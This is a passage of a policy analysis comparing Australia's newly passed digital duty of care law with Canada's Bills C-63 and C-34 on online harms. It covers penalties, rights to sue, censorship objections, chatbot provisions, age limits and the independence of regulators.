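The lower house approved the bill in October with 23 amendments. The opposition Coalition was against it, and no party has a majority in the Senate, so the government needed the Greens. It reached a deal with them on 24 November, and Parliament passed the law the next day.

Two of the largest changes came from that deal. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, and the Greens had this raised to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Individuals and groups also gained the right to sue a platform that breaches its duty, and an external complaints body will offer them a faster route. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, gives the rest of the main provisions:

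- Social media platforms must offer an easily found switch that turns off algorithmic feeds.
- Platforms must assess the risks of addictive design, such as endless scroll.
- AI chatbots may not build emotional intimacy with children.
- Low-risk services, such as a café's website, are exempt.

The duty covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media, and it takes effect in a year. It replaces the industry codes and the Expectations, but the removal schemes continue with stronger powers.

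The central obligation also changed, and companies must now "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). This wording emphasises a company's conduct more than whether it achieves complete safety, as a duty of care should. But it is hardly more precise than the September draft, and the clarity of the standard was one of the disputed points in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

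The right to sue departs clearly from Carnegie's model, which left enforcement to the regulator. Taylor (2026) says in *Digital duty of care laws* that it may give Australians a clearer way to claim for recognised psychological harm from addictive features. Claimants will probably find it hard to use. The regulator can act on a foreseeable risk, but claimants would normally have to prove that the platform's breach caused their own injury, and research on social media rarely establishes causation even for large groups.

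### One duty or several?

In form, Australia has adopted the single duty that Farthing and Woods wanted. One provision imposes it, and a company breaches that duty if it skips its risk assessment or mismanages a design feature. Carnegie had anticipated this arrangement in its 2021 submission, which described a general obligation as "a form of basket" that could hold more specific ones.

The September draft was less unified in substance, because what a company owed depended on who the user was and, for adults, largely on whether the material was on a list. If a lawful feature foreseeably harmed adults without exposing them to listed material, the company had to include it in the risk assessment and manage it "appropriately", but the definition of a safe environment did not cover it. Farthing and Woods had criticised the same gap in the UK Act. The compulsory switch for algorithmic feeds narrows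 the gap, but only for adults who use the switch. For children, the law comes much nearer to the Carnegie model, because it treats the design of a service as a source of harm in its own right.

In the case of the 14-year-old whose recommender turns to self-harm videos, the draft would have required the company to assess and reduce the risk that its recommender spread such material, which was on the draft's list for all users. If the service counted as social media, the draft also prohibited any recommender based on the child's account data. Carnegie would have let the company decide between switching the feature off and making it safer. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it also removes recommendations that do a child no harm. And since Australian platforms must already keep under-16s from holding accounts, many 14-year-olds may watch without logging in, where a rule about account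 data would not help them. They would then depend on the company's general duty to protect children from harmful material and design.

### The censorship objection

Angus Taylor, the leader of the opposition, called the law "authoritarian" and "a blank check for political censorship", and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that it would burden American companies more than their competitors. He also argued that vague definitions of harm combined with large penalties would "push platforms to censor lawful speech".

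The two men were describing different dangers. One is that a government will use the law against its critics. The September draft let the communications minister add to the lists of harmful material by legislative instrument, after taking the Commissioner's advice, and the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* objected to this power. Carnegie's own draft bill had kept ministers out of writing the codes. The other danger is that a company that faces a huge fine for leaving a post up, and none for taking it down, will remove doubtful posts, even if nobody has any ill intent. This worry extends beyond the right. Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) supported new obligations on companies but warned of "over-capture" and the censorship of particular communities.

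Anika Wells, the communications minister, compared the law to compulsory seatbelts and said that a company should be responsible for the risks of what it builds. She also pointed out that the 5% maximum lies between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum. Some of the changes to the bill address the critics' objections. The September draft had listed material promoting "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children, which could have included much ordinary political argument. Parliament passed a tighter definition, which Wells said was aimed at violence and harassment, not opinions about feminism. By the time the bill reached the Senate committee, it also excluded public interest, religious and harm reduction material.

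Woods and Perrin have a more general reply. Carnegie UK Trust told the Australian government in 2021 that most design measures let speech continue and affect only how visible it is, how fast it spreads or, sometimes, how people express it. A platform might switch off automatic play or limit how many people can receive a forwarded message, and neither measure requires anyone to judge what a post says. This argument works well for the switch on algorithmic feeds and for limits on endless scroll.

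It works less well for the lists. A company cannot protect people from material that encourages drug use or praises a terrorist act without deciding which posts do so, and deleting a post is usually cheaper than redesigning a recommender. Reducing a post's visibility can also restrict speech, because a campaigner whose videos no longer appear in anyone's feed can still publish them but has lost most of the audience. The Online Safety Act Network concedes that systems and content cannot be fully separated, and that deliberately demoting certain speakers is closer to regulating content. It adds that a platform could get some decisions wrong and still meet its duty of care, which ought to reduce the pressure to over-remove. That depends on how the Commissioner and the courts apply the standard, and a platform that also faces private claims for damages may not want to take the risk.

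## Canada: the duty to act responsibly in Bills C-63 and C-34

Unlike Australia, Canada has not yet passed an online safety law. Its government has proposed three schemes since 2021. It dropped the first, which relied on removing content, after heavy criticism. Bill C-63 of February 2024 died in Parliament, and a committee of MPs is now studying Bill C-34 of June 2026. Both bills centre on a "duty to act responsibly", the Canadian name for a platform's general duty to reduce the risk that users encounter harmful content.

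### From takedown to a general duty

The July 2021 plan dealt with five kinds of content: child sexual exploitation, terrorism, incitement to violence, hate speech, and intimate images shared without consent. Platforms would have had to take all reasonable measures to find such content and block it in Canada, and to report some of it to the police and the intelligence service. The governing Liberals drew on Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which made large platforms remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours, according to Tenove and Tworek (2024), in *What Lessons Did Canada Learn Before Creating Its Online Harms Bill?*

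Most people who answered the government's consultation supported regulation in principle. But many feared for freedom of expression, privacy and the rights of some marginalised groups, as Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024) recount in the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63*. They particularly disliked the reports to the police and the focus on moderating content.

The government already had an alternative. Six months earlier, the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression had published its first report, *Harms Reduction* (Anderson, Caron-Malenfant et al., 2021). The Public Policy Forum, a think tank, had convened the commission with some federal funding, and its seven members included Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice of Canada. The report recommended a statutory duty to act responsibly. Platforms would have to show that they were taking reasonable measures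 to avoid harm, and a new regulator would enforce the duty through a code of conduct and require regular public risk assessments. The commissioners rejected general takedown deadlines because they expected these would lead companies to remove too much. The one exception was content that posed an imminent threat to someone's safety, which the regulator could order a platform to take down within 24 hours.

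One commissioner, the free speech lawyer Jameel Jaffer, did not fully endorse the duty. The report left the duty's content almost entirely to Parliament and the regulator, so he could not tell how much it would restrict free expression. Critics of C-34 made much the same objection five years later.

After the consultation, the government moved towards the Commission's approach. In March 2022 it appointed 12 experts, who recommended a duty to act responsibly under which companies would assess and reduce the risks of their services and report on what they had done. The experts' disagreements on other points showed how hard it was even to define "online harms", according to *Online-harms advisory panel's report reveals a struggle to define the problem* (Patriquin, 2022). A citizens' assembly then reviewed their advice. It was the last of three, which together involved more than 90 people (Public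 Policy Forum, *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression*, 2022). Its members wanted an independent regulator, an ombudsperson, and risk assessments that paid particular attention to children and marginalised groups.

Some people took part at several stages, which may help explain why the idea lasted. Taylor Owen of McGill University was the Commission's research adviser and later joined the expert group. Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia gave evidence to the Commission and sat on the expert group.

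### What Bill C-63 required

The main part of C-63, the Online Harms Act, applied to social media services, including livestreaming sites and pornography sites with user uploads. Regulations would set the number of users that brought a service within the Act, and the cabinet could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk. Search engines and private messages were outside its scope. The Act concerned seven kinds of harmful content:

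- sexual abuse material involving children, including content that revictimises survivors;
- intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes;
- material that encourages a child to self-harm;
- material used to bully a child;
- incitement to violence;
- incitement to terrorism or violent extremism;
- content that foments hatred.

The duty to act responsibly required a company to take measures to reduce the risk that users would meet any of the seven types of harmful content. In judging those measures, the regulator would consider how well they worked, the size of the service, and the company's technical and financial capacity. A company could escape a penalty by showing that it had exercised due diligence. These provisions served much the same purpose as the phrase "reasonably practicable" in Carnegie UK's draft bill.

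Each company also had to publish a digital safety plan and send it to the regulator. The plan had to include a risk assessment, describe the company's measures and their effectiveness, and state the volume of harmful content on the service.

The two other main duties were more specific. The duty to protect children required design features that regulations would prescribe, such as parental controls. The duty to make certain content inaccessible applied only to child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which a company generally had to block within 24 hours of flagging them itself or receiving a user's report. Anyone in Canada could complain to the regulator about either type of content. That would have helped a woman whose intimate pictures someone had posted on a service she had never joined, a situation that had concerned Woods and Perrin.

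A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the Act, and an ombudsperson would support users. The Commission could impose penalties of up to 6% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater. For some offences, such as defying one of the Commission's orders, a court could impose a fine of up to 8% or C$25 million.

C-63 had the Carnegie model's steps of assessment, mitigation and review, but its general duty was narrower because its list of harms, unlike Carnegie's, was exhaustive. A feature that kept adults scrolling all night would have breached the duty only if it exposed them to listed content. The bill also left out disinformation, an omission that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, attributed to concern for free expression.

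If the 14-year-old's recommender started showing self-harm videos, the company would have had to assess that risk, reduce it, and report in its safety plan whether its measures had worked. It could have chosen the remedy unless regulations prescribed one, and the 24-hour rule would not have applied. But the definition covered only material that advocates or counsels self-harm. A stream of videos about despair that did neither might have been excluded, however badly it affected the child.

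Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told MPs in 2024 that the bill's approach was sensible but that its effects on illegal sexual content would be hard to measure (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #124 for Canadian Heritage*). Nobody knows how much of this content a platform carries, he said, so nobody can tell what share the platform catches. The Carnegie model has the same difficulty, because continuing review depends on knowing whether a measure has worked.

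Most of the opposition to C-63 concerned its other parts, which would have created a hate crime offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and revived human rights complaints about online hate speech. In December 2024 the government agreed to separate these parts from the platform rules, and the justice committee began to study the bill. In January 2025 Justin Trudeau said he would step down as prime minister, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. The bill died when the session ended, as CP24's *Advocates calls on federal government to protect children online* (2026) recounts.

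### The connection with the UK

Laidlaw told the justice committee that the duty to act responsibly was "generally the same as the duty of care in the U.K.", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She said the term came from the Commission on Democratic Expression, which had advised against "duty of care" because that phrase belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and might confuse a court.

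The Commission's 2021 report is consistent with her account. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the new duty was "not the basis for a civil wrong" and described the UK's planned duty of care as "similar". Woods and Perrin had kept the tort term "duty of care" but also gave individuals no right to sue for breach.

Laidlaw's testimony is good evidence that the two duties serve the same purpose. It is weaker evidence that one was based on the other, because she also compared the Canadian duty to the EU's risk management obligations, which Carnegie UK may not have influenced.

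The Commission's sources on the duty of care trace back to the British government rather than to Carnegie UK. Its 2021 report cites the Online Harms White Paper and does not mention Woods, Perrin or Carnegie UK anywhere, even in its lists of witnesses and written submissions. The witness on international approaches was Alexander Brown of the University of East Anglia. *Processes, People, and Public Accountability*, a research paper for the Commission by Tenove and Tworek, describes the British plan at some length, but it cites the government's consultation response and an article by another academic, Damian Tambini.

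In his foreword to the Commission's second report, *Final Report 2022* (Anderson, Chun and colleagues), Edward Greenspon, the head of the Public Policy Forum, likened a platform's duty to a landlord's duty to keep a high-rise safe for tenants. Carnegie UK had earlier compared a social network to an office or a theme park. The similarity may reflect Carnegie UK's influence, but landlords' duties are well known, and Greenspon could easily have thought of the comparison himself.

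A parliamentary committee recommended in 2022 that the Canadian government explore the UK and Australian models, and the government considered both, along with the EU's, while developing C-63, according to Benmoussa and colleagues. There is no known direct contact between Carnegie UK and Canadian lawmakers or their advisers, and neither Woods nor Perrin is known to have given evidence in Canada. The expert group's published summaries do not attribute remarks to individuals, so it would be hard to tell whether a member had drawn on Carnegie's work. On the available evidence, any influence was indirect, through the British government's adoption of the idea.

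### What Bill C-34 keeps and adds

The government introduced C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It keeps C-63's seven kinds of content, three main duties, safety plans and Digital Safety Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. It leaves out C-63's changes to criminal and human rights law. Owen had urged this approach shortly before the bill appeared, in *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0*. He argued that C-63's platform rules were sound and shared their basic design with the laws of the UK, the EU, Australia and Ireland.

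The largest addition to the scope is AI chatbots, which Australia's new law also covers. Their providers must reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and must have emergency measures for users in crisis. Owen explains that chatbots need their own rules because a social media platform mostly causes harm by distributing what others have made, whereas a chatbot generates the content itself, in a private exchange that can imitate intimacy. He cites the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's conversations, and some employees wanted to refer the case, but the company's leaders decided it did not meet their threshold.

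The duty to prevent harmful behaviour is closer to Carnegie's model than the bill's general duty for social media is, because it covers what the product does as well as the content users see.

The government also intends to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The Commission could exempt a service that had sufficient safeguards for children. Owen had proposed a similar temporary pause that would end for each platform once it proved its product was safe for young users. He preferred this to a permanent ban, which gives a company no reason to improve its design.

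MPs debated the bill in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026), *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The bill must then return to the full House before going to the Senate.

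### Objections in committee and the government's answers

Much of what C-34 would require depends on regulations not yet written, including those on age checks, design features for children, and tools for blocking, flagging and labelling content. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues unsettled. One government MP had replied that dealing with them all would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist found implausible. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) gives a better answer, that the Commission must be able to adjust the rules as risks and technology change.

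Parliament can name the subjects that a company must address without prescribing the solutions. Carnegie's model leaves the details to a regulator, and a statute that specified how recommenders should work would soon be out of date. Laidlaw suggested to the heritage committee that the bill require safety plans to cover "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards". The company in the example would then know from the start that it had to deal with its recommender. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told the committee that he was open to amendments but did not take up this one.

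The age limit would require platforms to close their services to account holders under 16 before seeking an exemption from a Commission that has yet to be set up. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, cited government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work, and platforms could not get an exemption until then. Meanwhile, they would have to check the ages of all their users. Most adults would probably pass on the basis of their account history, but people who seemed close to 16 would need photo ID or a face scan. Geist adds that the bill sets neither criteria nor a deadline for exemptions. Brendan Hanley, a government MP, defended the bill as an "earned exemption model".

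Laidlaw proposed delaying the age limit until the Commission could assess safety plans. This would reduce the number of age checks and still give platforms a reason to improve, but it would leave children without the restriction for a year or more. Owen had supported a pause partly because parents were tired of waiting for a regulator.

Matt Hatfield of the digital rights group OpenMedia would prefer to drop the age limit. He told the committee on 17 November that the government's own expert panel had never recommended it. He also cited studies that found 70 to 85% of under-16s in Australia were still on social media a year after the country's ban began. Schuler writes in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that Hatfield wants a duty of care for all users and a stronger one for young people.

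Hatfield's other main concern was the Commission's independence. He said it would have less structural independence than Canada's Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than the broadcasting regulator. He asked for MPs from all parties to vet nominees and for a parliamentary committee to review the most important regulations. The case for such safeguards is strong, because the Commission would write many of the rules, judge whether companies had met them, and decide which platforms could keep their younger users. Miller is generally open to amendments, but that does not commit him to any of these safeguards.

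The dispute over hate speech is about how far the bill would restrict expression. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) acknowledges that the bill engages the right to free expression. The Conservatives want it to use the stricter definition of hatred from criminal law. The government can answer that C-34 sends nobody to prison and requires platforms only to reduce users' exposure to hate speech, not to remove it. As in Australia, critics fear that large penalties will lead platforms to delete lawful posts anyway. Hatfield proposed requiring companies to assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, and requiring the Commission to do the same when it reviews their plans. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of the largest platforms.
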